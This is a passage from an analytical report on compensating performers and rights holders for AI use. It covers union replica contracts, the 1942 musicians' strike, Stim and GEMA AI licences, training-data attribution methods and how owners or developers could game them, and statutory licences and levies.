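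The game contract has the clearest reporting rule. Within 90 days of a release, the company must report which characters used a replica and how it calculated the pay. For a character with 6,000 lines at the Replica Studios rate, a 5% error would cost the actor about $957. A report that showed the total could reveal the error, but the companies produce the figures themselves. Under the union's contract for smaller game companies, employers must help the union determine how they used a replica, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Contract Bulletin A.I. for Interactive*.

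In advertising, performers can ask for a copy of any commercial made with their replica, and the union can inspect production records in a dispute. The union and the advertisers also plan to develop an automated service that monitors where commercials run. It could catch commercials that run past their paid period, and a joint industry fund would pay for it, so the money would not come out of an individual actor's fee. The service would be less useful for finding replicas that a company has disguised by altering the face or voice. Claims for unpaid use must normally reach the company within six months after the commercial's period of use ends.

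A union can take a case to arbitration on behalf of an actor who would not risk a lawsuit over a few thousand dollars. It is less certain how arbitrators will apply the new rules. In 2023, the union believed that older clauses giving producers broad rights over replicas were void, but it had no arbitration decision to support this.

Even a good contract may not protect a performer if the company goes out of business. Under the 2026 film contract, a producer that sells a replica remains responsible unless the union approves the new owner and that owner accepts the same duties. The union warned in 2023 that bankruptcy law might allow exceptions. The consent requirement can stop a new owner from using an actor's voice, but it doesn't help the actor collect unpaid fees from a company with no money.

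### Work outside the contracts

SAG-AFTRA cannot set terms for companies that have not signed with it. In fields its contracts cover, its rules forbid members to license replicas for productions that are not under a union contract. This prevents members from undercutting the union's minimums, but companies can turn to non-members, including people who sell their voices for a few cents per 1,000 characters. The rule could also be hard to follow for members who offer a clone on an open marketplace, because they may not know what each customer is making.

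The contracts pay actors least reliably for jobs lost to synthetic performers. An actor replaced by their own replica can claim a fee for the scene, but one who would have been cast in an all-synthetic commercial usually can't show that they would have got the part. The advertiser may contribute to the benefit plans, but that doesn't replace the lost session and use fees, and an actor who works too little may not earn enough to qualify for the union's health plan. If synthetic performers take a large share of the work, actors' total earnings could fall even if the minimum rates for replicas don't.

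## Collective licences for music

Recorded music once threatened American musicians much as synthetic performers now threaten actors. About 22,000 theatre musicians lost their jobs when sound films arrived in 1927, according to the American Federation of Musicians' (AFM) *125 Years*, and radio stations later replaced live bands with records. In the 1940s the union won a royalty on its members' new records and spent the money on work for musicians. Collecting societies in Sweden and Germany now want AI companies to pay both for training on songs and for the music their systems generate. The big record companies have mostly made private deals instead.

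### The recording strike of 1942

A musician who played on a record earned a wage for the session and nothing from sales or broadcasts. A court ruled in 1940 that performers had no further rights in a record once the company had sold it, so the union could not charge radio stations. Its president, James Petrillo, sought payment from the record companies instead. Union members stopped recording on August 1, 1942 (Mars, 2016, *The Silence Was Deafening*). The largest companies had stockpiled recordings, but Decca had too few to last and agreed to a royalty in 1943. RCA Victor and Columbia lost customers to the companies that had settled, and gave in on November 11, 1944.

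Motion Picture Herald (1944) reported that the royalty ranged from a quarter of a cent on a 25-cent record to two cents on a $2 record, or 1% of the retail price. A record that sold a million copies at 50 cents would have brought in about $5,000, or $500 each if ten studio musicians had split it. The union instead put all the royalties into one fund and divided it among its roughly 700 local branches by number of members. The money paid musicians to give free concerts in parks, schools and hospitals.

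Petrillo wanted the money to go to the musicians whom records had harmed, few of whom played on records. He claimed that recording was ruining the jobs of 60% of the union's members. A royalty for the players on each record would have gone to musicians who still had studio work. It would also have required tracking who played on each one, whereas the fund required only the companies' sales figures. The fund collected about $4.5 million and paid 45,000 musicians around $100 each.

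The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 made such payments to a union illegal. After a second strike, which lasted most of 1948, the record companies agreed to pay an independent trustee, who spent the money on the same kind of concert. Shareholders of the record companies challenged this arrangement too, but Judge Gignoux (1959) held in *Shapiro v. Rosenbaum* that the trustee did not represent the union and that the payments were legal.

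Recording and film musicians in Los Angeles were less satisfied, and alleged in two lawsuits that the union had diverted their wages to members elsewhere, who far outnumbered them. The money included payments for showing films on television, the kind of reuse for which actors later won individual residuals. In *Atkinson v. Superior Court*, Traynor (1957) allowed a California court to hear the claims but did not decide whether they were true. Variety's *Music Trust Fund Allocations Soaring* (1956) reported that the trust would spend nearly $4 million the following year, up from $2.8 million.

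Some of the Los Angeles musicians formed a rival union in 1958. The AFM won back the right to represent musicians at the film studios two years later, after letting committees of recording musicians join negotiations. The AFM also redirected part of the royalties to a pension fund and a special payments fund, which pays residuals to recording musicians. The concert fund still exists, as the Music Performance Trust Fund (2022). Record companies that sign the union's contract still pay a small percentage of sales and streaming revenue into several funds, but nothing extra directly to the musicians on a given track, according to the American Federation of Musicians' *SRLA Signatory Packet rates through 7.31.2026* (2026).

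### Stim's licence in Sweden

Stim, the Swedish collecting society, represents more than 100,000 songwriters, composers and publishers. In September 2025 it signed what it called the world's first licence between a music rights society and an AI music company (Desmarais, 2025, *Swedish music rights group signs licensing agreement with AI company*). The licensee was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up whose users make covers and AI-generated songs.

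Under Stim's licence, a developer pays an upfront sum for training, then a share of its revenue once people use the service. Stim's public description doesn't include the sum or the percentage. A developer that retrains the model or builds a new version needs a new licence, according to Stim's *License for AI services*.

Stim splits the training money equally among all the works in the licence. It divides the money from generated songs by attribution, so a work earns more if it had more influence on those songs. Stim's *FAQ* calls attribution "relatively new and untested". If the results are unreliable, Stim instead divides this money according to how the AI service used each work in its training data.

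Suppose Songfox paid $20,000 for training on 10,000 songs, and later another $20,000 from its revenue. Each song would earn $2 from the training money. If one song was credited with 1% of the influence on everything users generated, and Stim trusted that attribution, it would earn another $200, bringing the songwriter's income to $202. If Stim didn't trust the attribution, the fallback would apply. The song would then earn only another $2, for a total of $4, assuming the developer had used all the songs equally.

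Stim requires developers to use an outside attribution company, such as its partner Sureel, and to send in monthly analyses. *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence*, published by CISAC, the international confederation of collecting societies, presents every AI output as traceable to the works that influenced it and the revenue as auditable in real time. Stim's FAQ is more cautious and easier to believe, since Stim would not need a fallback if tracing always worked.

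Users may release their songs on streaming services, but large advertising campaigns, television, radio and film require a separate agreement. The developer must also make sure that AI songs do not reduce the royalties that streaming services pay for other music. This condition is unusual because most payments for training come with no protection against competition from the model. It may be hard to enforce, since a developer has little control over a song once a user has uploaded it to a streaming service.

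### GEMA's 30%

GEMA, the German society, had published a licensing model a year earlier, in September 2024. The society rejected a buyout, arguing in *AI and music* that a single payment for training data was far too little compared with what AI companies could earn.

The first part of the model applies to companies that offer generative AI in Germany, wherever they trained it. They would pay 30% of the AI system's net income, including income from subscriptions. GEMA's *Two components* does not define "net", and the definition can make a large difference to payments, as Hollywood's accounts for *Coming to America* show.

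A company with little or no income would still owe a minimum royalty based on how much music its system generates. GEMA has not published the amount. If it were a tenth of a cent per song, a free service that generated 50 million songs and earned $100,000 from advertising would owe $50,000, compared with $30,000 under a 30% revenue share alone. The minimum moves some of the risk of an unprofitable product from songwriters to the developer, and counting songs is much easier than tracing what influenced them. It also makes free trials more expensive, which gives developers a commercial reason to resist it.

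The second part covers later uses of AI songs, such as background music in shops or streaming. GEMA wants its members to receive at least as much from these uses as they would from music written entirely by humans. If a shop pays $30 a month to play human music and nothing to play AI music, it has a reason to switch. An equal charge would remove that reason, much as the union's fee for synthetic performers in commercials does. But the shop or platform would have to know which songs came from AI, and GEMA would have to show that those songs rely on its members' work.

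### Licences without many customers

As of late 2026, neither Stim nor GEMA appears to have published how much its members have received from generative AI. Stim launched its licence with two start-ups, Songfox and Sureel, and deliberately limited the number of songs. The licence covers only works whose creators have explicitly agreed, according to RouteNote. GEMA does not name any company that has taken its generative licence. It says its other AI product, a dataset called PLAI, is for tools that analyse or transcribe music and do not generate songs.

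Other societies are preparing to license music to AI companies. Canada's SOCAN, which has more than 200,000 members, approved the start-up Musical AI as an attribution provider in July 2026, according to ArtistDirect's *SOCAN Partners with Musical AI to Secure Songwriter Rights in AI-Generated Music* (2026). The partnership sets up a way to divide money from AI companies, but it still needs those companies to pay.

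GEMA has had more success in court. On July 31, 2026, a Munich court ruled largely in its favour against the AI song generator Suno over six songs, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5". The court found that Suno had taken the songs from YouTube by getting around its download restrictions, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). It also held that Suno's model had memorised the songs, and that both the training and its output infringed copyright.

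*Tysk dom mot AI-musik kan få globala konsekvenser* (Colliander, 2026) reports that Suno must disclose what it earned from the infringement and pay damages, which the court has yet to set. The ruling is not final, and a similar ruling against OpenAI from November 2025 is under appeal (*KI-Urteil*, 2026). If the rulings stand, an AI company that wants to operate in Germany will have to weigh GEMA's price, 30% of its net income, against the cost of being sued again, and may find that price more reasonable than it does now.

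### The record companies' private deals

A song usually involves at least two copyrights, one in the composition and one in the recording. Collecting societies such as Stim and GEMA mainly license compositions, while record companies control most commercially successful recordings. Stim's first licence also covers recordings, but only from a selected catalogue. Most developers that want to train on recordings therefore also need a licence from a label or distributor.

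The three largest record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno and its rival Udio in 2024. Universal settled with Udio in autumn 2025, and Warner settled with both services. Universal said its deal combined compensation for past use with licences for new products. The sums and royalty rates are secret. In June 2026, Sony's cases against both services were still unsettled, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026).

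Universal signed a multi-year partnership with ElevenLabs in September 2026 (Nehrkorn, 2026, *ElevenLabs schließt erste Lizenzvereinbarung mit einem Majorlabel*). The French music company Believe signed one with Suno the same week (Schwarzkopp, 2026, *Believe geht KI-Deal mit Suno ein*). All three major music companies have also licensed their music to Klay, a start-up whose planned service lets listeners remix existing recordings.

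Warner said that its artists could choose whether Suno's users may generate music with their names, voices and likenesses. Artists who agree are consenting to something close to a digital replica. The choice leaves open whether artists can keep old recordings out of training when the label owns them, and a featured artist's consent does not cover other musicians on the recording, such as the drummer.

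The American Federation of Musicians (AFM) sued Universal and Warner in New York in June 2026. It claims that they licensed recordings to two AI companies without paying the musicians who played on them, according to Law360's *Musicians Say UMG, Warner Stiffed Them On AI Licensing*. Nyheter24's *Musikjättar stäms över AI-pengar* (2026) explains that the union relies on a part of its contract that requires payment when a company puts a recording to a new use. Universal said it wanted to resolve the matter through negotiation, and Warner said it was disappointed. Warner has since asked the court to dismiss the case. The union says musicians have received no offer of "compensation or credit", according to Mixmag's *Warner Music asks court to throw out musicians' union lawsuit*.

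If the union wins, session musicians will have a claim even though they own no rights in the recordings and had no part in the deals. A deal may cover a label's entire catalogue for one undisclosed sum, so the court or the parties would have to decide how much of it to assign to each recording. The labels may also argue that some of the money settled past infringement and did not pay for a new use.

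### Terms for independent artists

Independent musicians often release their music through a distributor, which delivers it to streaming services and passes on the income. On November 18, 2026, the distributor Symphonic announced a deal with Sonilo, a start-up that generates soundtracks for videos. Artists and labels choose whether to take part, and Sonilo promises to report which recordings contributed to its music. Neither company has disclosed what Sonilo pays or how many artists have joined, according to Hypebot's *AI Companies Want Independent Music. This Time, They're Asking Permission* (2026).

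The terms of Symphonic's general AI programme are public, though the Sonilo deal may differ. Artists receive 80% of the net revenue Symphonic collects, with no guaranteed minimum. They have to license everything in their account or nothing, and they cannot freely opt in and out during their distribution contract. Licences Symphonic has already issued can continue after an artist leaves, and nobody can remove the music from a trained model.

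The artist's 80% share is four times the average in Shutterstock's fund, but both are percentages of whatever the AI company agreed to pay. If a developer paid $500,000 for 200,000 recordings, and Symphonic had no costs to deduct, each recording would earn its artist $2, and an artist with 40 recordings would receive $80. The all-or-nothing rule may matter more to that artist than the percentage, because one song with a borrowed sample or a co-writer who objects could keep the other 39 out of the deal.

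LANDR, another distributor, has set aside $1 million for advances to artists who license their music for AI, and those artists still share in later revenue, according to Sound On Sound's *LANDR expand Fair Trade AI programme*.

| Scheme | What the company pays | How the scheme divides the money | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM recording fund (1943–47) | About 1% of each record's retail price | Wages for free concerts, allocated by branch membership | $4.5 million collected |
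| GEMA (2024) | 30% of net income or a minimum, plus charges for later use | Not specified in the model | No licensee named |
| Stim (2025) | Upfront sum and revenue share | Equally for training, by attribution for output | Songfox was the first licensee |
| Symphonic's general programme (2026) | Varies by deal | 80% to artists and labels, 20% to Symphonic | No totals published |

### Whether refusing together works

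The 1942 strike is good evidence that people with little individual power can win a royalty by jointly refusing to record. The record companies could easily replace any one trumpet player, but they could not make new band recordings without the union. Even so, the largest companies held out for more than two years.

Songwriters today are in a weaker position against AI companies, because a developer that has already copied the songs does not need anyone to come to a studio, and it can train on older music or on music from non-members. A collecting society's refusal to license therefore works only if a court will enforce it, so GEMA's bargaining power depends more on the Munich ruling than on the size of its membership. The early licences are weak evidence either way, since Songfox is a small start-up and no large AI company is known to have accepted GEMA's terms.

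A collecting society could even be charging developers for something the law lets them do for free. In *Licensing works for AI* (2026), Viveca Still, a Finnish government lawyer, asks whether Nordic societies comply with EU rules when they extend licences to uses that copyright exceptions already allow. She thinks it is uncertain how far the exception for text and data mining covers generative AI, but she is more certain that a developer needs permission to include protected works in its output. A licence that covers both mining and output could overcharge for the mining, though a developer may be willing to pay a little extra to avoid a lawsuit.

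### Coverage and small sums

A voluntary licence is worth more to a developer when it covers more music, but broad coverage is hard to achieve, as Stim's licence for podcasts shows. Launched in December 2026, it lets podcasters clear both songs and recordings in one agreement, for 4.6 öre (about half a US cent) per minute of music streamed. The licence covers five million recordings but none from Sony or Warner, according to The News International's *Sweden launches one-stop music license for podcasts* (2026). A podcaster can pick a different song, but an AI developer who wants a model trained on most popular music would still have to negotiate with the missing companies. Creators outside a voluntary scheme would also receive nothing from it, whereas a compulsory scheme could include them.

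Administration was not a large cost in the earlier case. In its first ten years, the musicians' trust received over $23 million and spent about $1.3 million, or just under 6%, on administration. It made more than 1.35 million payments, which averaged about $12 and cost roughly $1 each to administer. A society that already pays its members for broadcasts can add AI income to the same payments at little extra cost. Attribution would add to the cost, and a report on thousands of songs that earn $2 each could easily cost more than it is worth.

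Even if the licences succeeded, the sums would be modest. A study commissioned by GEMA and the French society Sacem forecasts that generative AI music will be worth just over $3 billion a year by 2028. If every provider paid 30% of that to the more than two million rights owners GEMA represents, they would each receive about $450 a year on average. CISAC predicts that music creators could lose up to 24% of their income to AI by the same year. At 24%, a songwriter who earns $10,000 a year in royalties would lose $2,400, more than five times the average payment. Both forecasts come from organisations that want AI companies to pay, and the worst case may never happen.

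A collective also has to decide how to divide the money, and its members may disagree. The AFM's fund gave nothing extra to the people who had made the records, and some of them left the union. Stim's equal division of training money favours songwriters with many little-known works, while attribution is likely to favour those with a few influential ones. If output income grows faster than training fees, more of the money will depend on attribution, which Stim considers unproven.

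## Tracing an AI output back to the works it was trained on

Stim divides part of its AI income by attribution, which means that someone has to estimate what each song contributed to the model's output.

One way to define a work's contribution is to ask how the output would differ if the developer had left the work out. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Copyright*, apply this idea to music:

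influence of a song = log-likelihood of the output with the song − log-likelihood of the output without it.

A generative model gives every possible output a probability, and the log-likelihood is the logarithm of that probability. If a developer retrains the model without a certain song and the probability of a tune it had generated falls by half, the song had a clear influence on that tune, whereas an unchanged probability means it had none.

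This "leave-one-out" test requires a new training run for every work. Even at $1,000 per run, far less than a commercial model costs to train, testing ten million works would cost $10 billion. The test also fails when works overlap. If two songs are nearly identical, removing either one changes little, so both score close to zero even if the model needed at least one of them.

### The Shapley value

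In one example, an AI music service would earn $60 if it trained only on catalogue A, $30 if it trained only on catalogue B, and $80 if it trained on both. The catalogues overlap, so together they bring in $10 less than the sum of their separate values.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is the average value a contributor adds across every order in which the contributors could join. For example, with two contributors, A and B, if A joins first, A adds $60 and B then adds $20. If B joins first, B adds $30 and A then adds $50. A's average is ($60 + $50) ÷ 2 = $55, and B's is ($20 + $30) ÷ 2 = $25.

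| Method | Catalogue A | Catalogue B | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | $40 | $40 | $0 |
| Removing one catalogue at a time | $50 | $20 | $10 |
| Shapley value | $55 | $25 | $0 |

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that pays out the whole sum, pays equal contributors equally, pays nothing to those who add nothing, and gives the same result whether two sources of income are divided separately or together.

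The difficulty is the number of combinations. *A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2018) points out that the computation needed for an exact calculation doubles with each added contributor. Five catalogues have 32 possible combinations, counting the empty one, 20 have more than a million, and 300 have more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

### Sharing revenue by output likelihood

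Nobody knows what a real AI service would have earned without a particular catalogue in its training data. In *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) therefore replace revenue with a measure of how much more likely a model is to generate a given output after training on a group of owners' works than after training only on public-domain material. They use these figures to calculate each owner's Shapley value, set negative values to zero and divide the money in proportion to the results.

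For paintings and logos, the researchers fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4, which means they trained the existing model further on a small collection. The owners were four painters (Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt) in one test and four brands in another. For text, they used Pythia, a language model with 410 million parameters, and treated collections such as Wikipedia and medical abstracts as separate owners.

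As one would expect, artists earned the largest share from pictures in their own style, and medical collections earned the largest share from medical text. In another test, with pictures of aquarium fish, the scheme ranked other fish above aquatic mammals, and furniture last. These tests only check whether the division of money is plausible, and the paper gives no figure for its accuracy.

When Wang and colleagues asked for Coca-Cola and DHL logos, which none of the four brands had supplied, the scheme divided the money almost equally among the four brands. They consider this reasonable because it favours nobody. But a royalty divided this way would pay four owners for an output that had little to do with any of them, unless the developer first set a lower total for such outputs.

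The scheme also doesn't settle how much the developer should keep. Wang and colleagues suggest treating the developer as one more contributor. In the example above, the developer would then receive $41.67, catalogue A $26.67 and catalogue B $11.67. The developer gets more than half because the data earns nothing without it. A large group of owners who could withhold their works together might not accept this split.

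Wang and colleagues expect their scheme to work best with a few owners. Small owners would receive little, and randomness in training could distort their shares.

### Estimating influence without retraining

Deng and colleagues wanted to divide money among thousands of songs, so they needed a method that took less computation. They call their system Generative Content ID, after the software YouTube uses to find copyrighted music in videos.

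It relies on influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing a work from the finished model. Each song pushes the model's parameters in a certain direction during training. The software calculates that push, called a gradient, and compares it with the push that would make the generated tune more likely. A song scores highly if the two pushes point the same way. The calculation also corrects for how strongly the rest of the training data resists a change in that direction:

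estimated influence = −(gradient for the output) × (inverse Hessian) × (gradient for the song).

The Hessian is a table that describes the curvature of the model's error as its parameters change. It is far too big to compute for a large model, so Deng and colleagues used two methods, TRAK and LoGra, that compress the gradients first.

The researchers tested both on written notes rather than audio. One model was trained on 5,000 pieces of mostly classical piano music and generated 178 new ones. The other, with 124 million parameters, was trained on 28,000 extracts of pop songs and generated 500. To check the estimates, the researchers removed random groups of pieces, retrained the models and compared the actual changes with the predicted ones. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the estimates put the groups in the right order, and 0 that the estimated order was unrelated to the actual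 one.

| Method | Correlation with retraining, piano | Correlation with retraining, pop |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| TRAK | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| LoGra | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Audio similarity (two measures) | Not tested | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| Melodic similarity | Not tested | 0.07 |

Deng and colleagues take this as evidence that the system is feasible. The estimates are clearly better than chance, but 0.41 is low for a payment system. If the scores roughly followed a bell curve, LoGra would put two groups of songs in the right order about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The test also used groups of songs, but an individual songwriter would be paid based on the score of a single song.

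Even if the scores were perfect, payments would depend on the rule for converting them into money. Deng and colleagues simulated several such rules for the 28,000 pop extracts. When only the most influential extract earned money from each new tune, the top 1% of extracts received 60% of the total, and at least 98% received nothing. When the 500 most influential extracts shared the money equally, the top 1% received 2.6%, which rose to 10.8% when the shares were weighted by rank. Songwriters would have to negotiate this rule as carefully as the royalty rate.

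### Similarity and influence

Similarity matching is a simpler method, in which software compares the new song with existing songs and credits those that sound most like it. In the pop test, it was almost useless for predicting what would happen if songs were removed from the training set, but it agreed with LoGra on the few most influential pieces. Fifteen students who rated pairs of recordings gave results much like the software's, so the poor predictions are probably not just a fault of the software.

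Some pieces sounded unlike the output but had a strong estimated influence on it. When the researchers removed these "hidden influencers" and retrained the model, it became less likely to produce the output. A royalty based on similarity would have paid the composers of these pieces little or nothing. An output can also sound like a song the model never trained on, because both use a common chord sequence. *Content ARCs* (Balan, Gilbert and Collomosse, 2025) likewise notes that resemblance between two images does not prove that one helped to produce the other.

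Similarity is still easier to check than influence, because anyone with both songs can compare them without access to the model. It may also be a better guide to lost sales, since a customer who wants something that sounds like a certain band may buy the imitation instead. Influence is the better measure if the royalty pays for a song's contribution to the model, but similarity may be better if the royalty compensates for competition.

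### Building attribution into training

Influence functions can work on a finished model, but they require its parameters and the training files. Some commercial systems need more. Sureel, the attribution company that works with Stim, has offered an "integrated" version for image generators that requires every training image and the full history of the model's parameters, gradients and errors. A "decoupled" version needs only the model's input, intermediate output and final output, but Sureel describes the integrated one as the most precise.

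For music, Sureel's software learns how to assign influence while the model trains. *Generating Music, Paying Musicians* explains that it therefore cannot work on models that Suno and Udio trained without it. A songwriter whose work was used to train one of those models would have to wait for a new version of the model or accept another way of dividing the money.

Sony AI's *Protecting Creators' Rights in the Age of AI* describes a different technique, tried on a text-to-music model trained on a large and varied collection. Researchers made the model selectively "forget" examples and measured how its behaviour changed. This avoids a full retraining but still requires access to the model.

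Water & Music's *How music AI attribution actually works* reports that Musical AI, Sureel and Soundverse promise to trace which works influenced an output, while LANDR, Source Audio and Lemonaide instead divide money by each owner's share of the dataset.

The company that calculates the scores should also be independent of anyone who gains from them. Billboard Philippines reports that Warner Music, which licenses its music to Suno, has acquired Sureel. Warner's recordings could compete with other owners' works for the same royalties. Nobody has shown that the acquisition affects the scores, but other owners now have more reason to want an outside audit.

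### Scores that change from run to run

Training on the same collection of works can produce different models, because the software sets the model's first parameters at random and shuffles the works. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) argues that standard methods don't properly account for this randomness, and proposes estimating a work's effect across many possible training runs.

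*f-INE* (2025) reports that influence scores are inconsistent from one run to another even when researchers remove a single item and retrain the model. A reliable answer would require repeating each removal and retraining several times, and doing it once already takes too much computation.

Later tests found similar problems in other settings. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) examined reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, and tested whether attribution could identify the attempts that had taught the model a certain behaviour. One method scored 0.624 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. When the researchers drew new outputs from the same model, the method scored 0.526, too close to chance to count as a success.

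The accuracy of tracing also depends on how a customer phrases a request. *DataDignity* (2026) tested language models with one to three billion parameters and measured how often the right source was among a method's ten best guesses. One method's guesses included the right source for about 77% of plain queries but only 14% to 22% of indirect ones. Paying the ten listed sources when the right one is missing would be worse than an equal split, because the payments would look more precise than they are.

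Scores for whole collections seem a little steadier than scores for single items. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), a study of models for data tables, grouped training items by their source. This raised the stability of rankings from 0.85 to 0.91 for one method and from 0.70 to 0.72 for another. But two methods can still disagree about who deserves credit, even when each gives steady results.

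That disagreement can lead to disputes. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. If one method gave a songwriter 3% of a pool and another gave 0.5%, the songwriter and the other owners would each have an expert to support their figure, and no affordable experiment could settle the dispute. A contract can prevent some of these arguments by naming the method, the software version and the number of repeated runs before anyone sees the scores.

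### Copies, subsidiaries and altered works

Contributors can also raise their scores by changing what they upload. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of two sellers with identical data, who each receive half under the Shapley value. If one of them uploads a second copy, that seller's share rises to two thirds, although the model is no better. With nine copies, that seller would receive 90%.

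Copying can increase a contributor's payment even when the works only partly overlap. In the music example, the owner of catalogue B could raise their payment from $25 to $26.67 by entering the catalogue twice. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that copying never lowers a contributor's total Shapley payment when works overlap in this way. Scoring works by removing one at a time would discourage exact copies, because each copy would score zero, but an original work that someone else had copied would also score zero.

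Developers can search for duplicates and delete them. It is harder to stop an owner from splitting one catalogue among several companies, because every file is different. For example, two record labels might own two albums each. Any one album would earn the AI service $48, any two $72, any three $84 and all four $90. Each label receives $45. If the first label moves each of its albums into a separate subsidiary, the calculation treats the subsidiaries as separate contributors. Their combined payment rises to $48, and the other label's falls to $42.

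Owners can try to gain a larger share by splitting their works into several groups, which Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, call a "shell company attack". They tested it on Wang and colleagues' scheme by splitting the Google and Sprite logos into two groups each. Google and Sprite then received larger shares than Vodafone for generated Vodafone logos. Lee and colleagues propose calculating a value for each picture and adding these up for each owner, so that splitting gains nothing, and they found a faster way to estimate the totals. Their method does not stop someone from copying another owner's valuable works, which they describe as an open problem.

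Small changes to a work can also raise its score. In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), who are not the team behind the Shapley scheme, made tiny alterations to images and swapped words in texts. They chose changes that made the items unusual for an earlier version of the model, because attribution methods tend to give unusual items more credit. In image tests, the supplier's share of the money grew to between 1.9 and 6.4 times its original size. For a small language model trained on Shakespeare, a supplier of 20 passages out of 6,274 raised its share from 0.35% to 0.92%. A songwriter could not easily do this to a released recording, but someone who produces material only to sell as training data could.

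### How a developer could lower the bill

The AI company has more control than any contributor because it decides how to train the model. *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026) shows that the company could reduce authors' payments without falsifying any data or knowing which attribution method an outside auditor uses.

Researchers trained a small language model on 20 popular old books, treating 15 as works whose authors were owed money and the other five as free to use. They estimated each book's contribution to the model's output with two methods, TRAK and LoGra. Under both, the 15 authors' share was initially 72 cents of every dollar. After the researchers trained the model further on the 15 paid books and made it partly unlearn the free ones, the authors' share fell to 26 cents under TRAK and 60 cents under LoGra.

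This happens because both methods' scores depend on the size of a work's gradient. When the model has learned a book well enough to predict it accurately, the book would change the parameters very little, so its score falls and its author loses money. The score rises for a book that the model no longer predicts as well, because that book would change the parameters a lot.

With the largest cut in payments, the model's accuracy in predicting the next character of the authors' books fell from 68% to 48%, although another AI model could more easily recognise whose style the output resembled. Extra training on the paid books alone cut payments by only 9% and 7%, and accuracy fell to about 61%. The model was small, with 11 million parameters, and nobody has shown that a real company has done this. But it would be hard to catch, because companies have ordinary technical reasons for both steps.

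A pro-rata pool would have given the 15 authors 75 cents of every dollar regardless of how the company trained the model. Another solution is to make the company pay outside owners a set percentage of its revenue and use attribution only to divide that sum. The company would then save nothing by shifting credit to free books, but it could still favour a catalogue that it owns or one with a lower royalty rate.

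Keating and colleagues also assume that the auditor sees the real model and training files, which in practice only the company can provide. An owner who relies on a company's attribution scores is in much the same position as a publisher who relies on Yahoo's logs, though the scores, unlike the logs, don't record actual events.

### When an equal split is better

Attribution has to be worth its cost. In the earlier example, a developer sets aside $100 million a year for ten million works, so an equal split pays $10 per work. If attribution cost $20 million a year and came out of the same fund, the average payment would fall to $8, and a work would need a score at least 25% above average to earn the original $10. A songwriter whose music was 10% more influential than average would receive $8.80, which is less than the equal split would have paid, even if attribution measured that influence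 correctly.

The measurement may also be wrong with today's methods. Random errors don't change the average payment, but they make each person's income less predictable without rewarding better work. A pro-rata pool is therefore the better choice for a typical song, photograph or article in a very large training set until attribution becomes much cheaper and more accurate.

A large owner, by contrast, could afford repeated tests. A label with a million of those ten million works would receive $10 million from an equal split, and a score 10% too low would cost it $1 million. Attribution is also more practical between a few large catalogues, because there are fewer combinations to test and errors in the scores of single works partly cancel out. A collecting society could use attribution to divide money between catalogues, then pay the songwriters within each one equally or by existing streaming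 figures. The contract would have to count companies with the same owner as one, or labels would gain by creating subsidiaries.

A pool pays the same for an influential work as for filler and, like Shutterstock's division by volume, rewards people who upload more. If nobody removes duplicates, copying is even more profitable than under the Shapley value, because each copy earns a full share. But software can easily find exact duplicates, a society can limit how many works it accepts from each member, and an owner can check the result by counting files.

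## Statutory licences and levies on AI companies

Stim and GEMA can offer AI companies a licence, but they cannot make anyone take it. Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright* describes the same limit in GPT-NL, a Dutch language model whose developers use only licensed material. The project has in effect built a levy by contract, but a contract can't make participation mandatory, and the large commercial developers that earn most of the money would never join voluntarily. A law could require them to pay through a statutory licence or a levy.

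### How the two schemes work

Under a statutory licence, the law permits the use and a public authority sets the price. The United States has long had one for songs. A band can record its own version of a released song without the songwriter's consent if it pays a rate that three government-appointed judges set. For AI training, an authority could hear evidence from developers, creators and consumers, then set a percentage of revenue for developers to pay to a collecting society. The society would divide the money among its members by a measure such as the number of works each supplied.

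A levy is a charge on a product or company, and it doesn't have to come with permission to use particular works. Many European countries charge one on blank discs, phones and other devices that people can use to copy music and films. The manufacturer or importer pays it on each device, and collecting societies distribute the money without finding out what each buyer copied. A levy on AI subscriptions could work the same way. Another option is to charge only AI products that compete with human work, such as news-writing software, and put the money into a social fund for journalists, so that nobody would need to match payments to works.

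Statutory licences and levies can overlap. A law that permits training in return for a percentage of revenue paid into one fund creates a statutory licence that collects money like a levy.

A creator's payment depends on several decisions besides the levy rate. If AI companies earn €8 billion a year in the European Union, a 2% levy would raise €160 million. Administration costs of 10% would leave €144 million. If three quarters of that (€108 million) goes to creators and the companies that hold their rights, and the law reserves half of this share for creators, they would receive €54 million, or €18 each for three million creators. Either doubling the rate or reserving the whole share for creators would double that amount.

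### Losing the right to refuse

Under a statutory licence, developers would no longer have to find each owner and negotiate a price. In *The economics of copyright and AI*, Peukert (2025) cites estimates that about 13% of European books still in copyright have no owner that anyone can identify or locate. Clearing the rights to old works can cost 20 to 50 times as much as scanning them.

A statutory licence takes away owners' right to refuse. A novelist who objects to AI on principle receives the same payment as one who welcomes it, and neither can hold out for more. A levy can preserve the right to refuse, for instance by letting owners have their works removed from training sets while the other owners share the money. Developers would then have to check the status of every work as well as pay the levy, so they would probably ask lawmakers for permission to use everything in return for paying.

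Peukert thinks removing the right to refuse is an advantage of statutory licensing. An owner who withdraws a work doesn't consider that users get a less representative model. A few large owners, such as stock photography sites, account for most of the works opted out so far, so the works that remain differ systematically from those that are missing. This argument is good when applied to large collections but much weaker when applied to a single poet, whose absence no user would notice.

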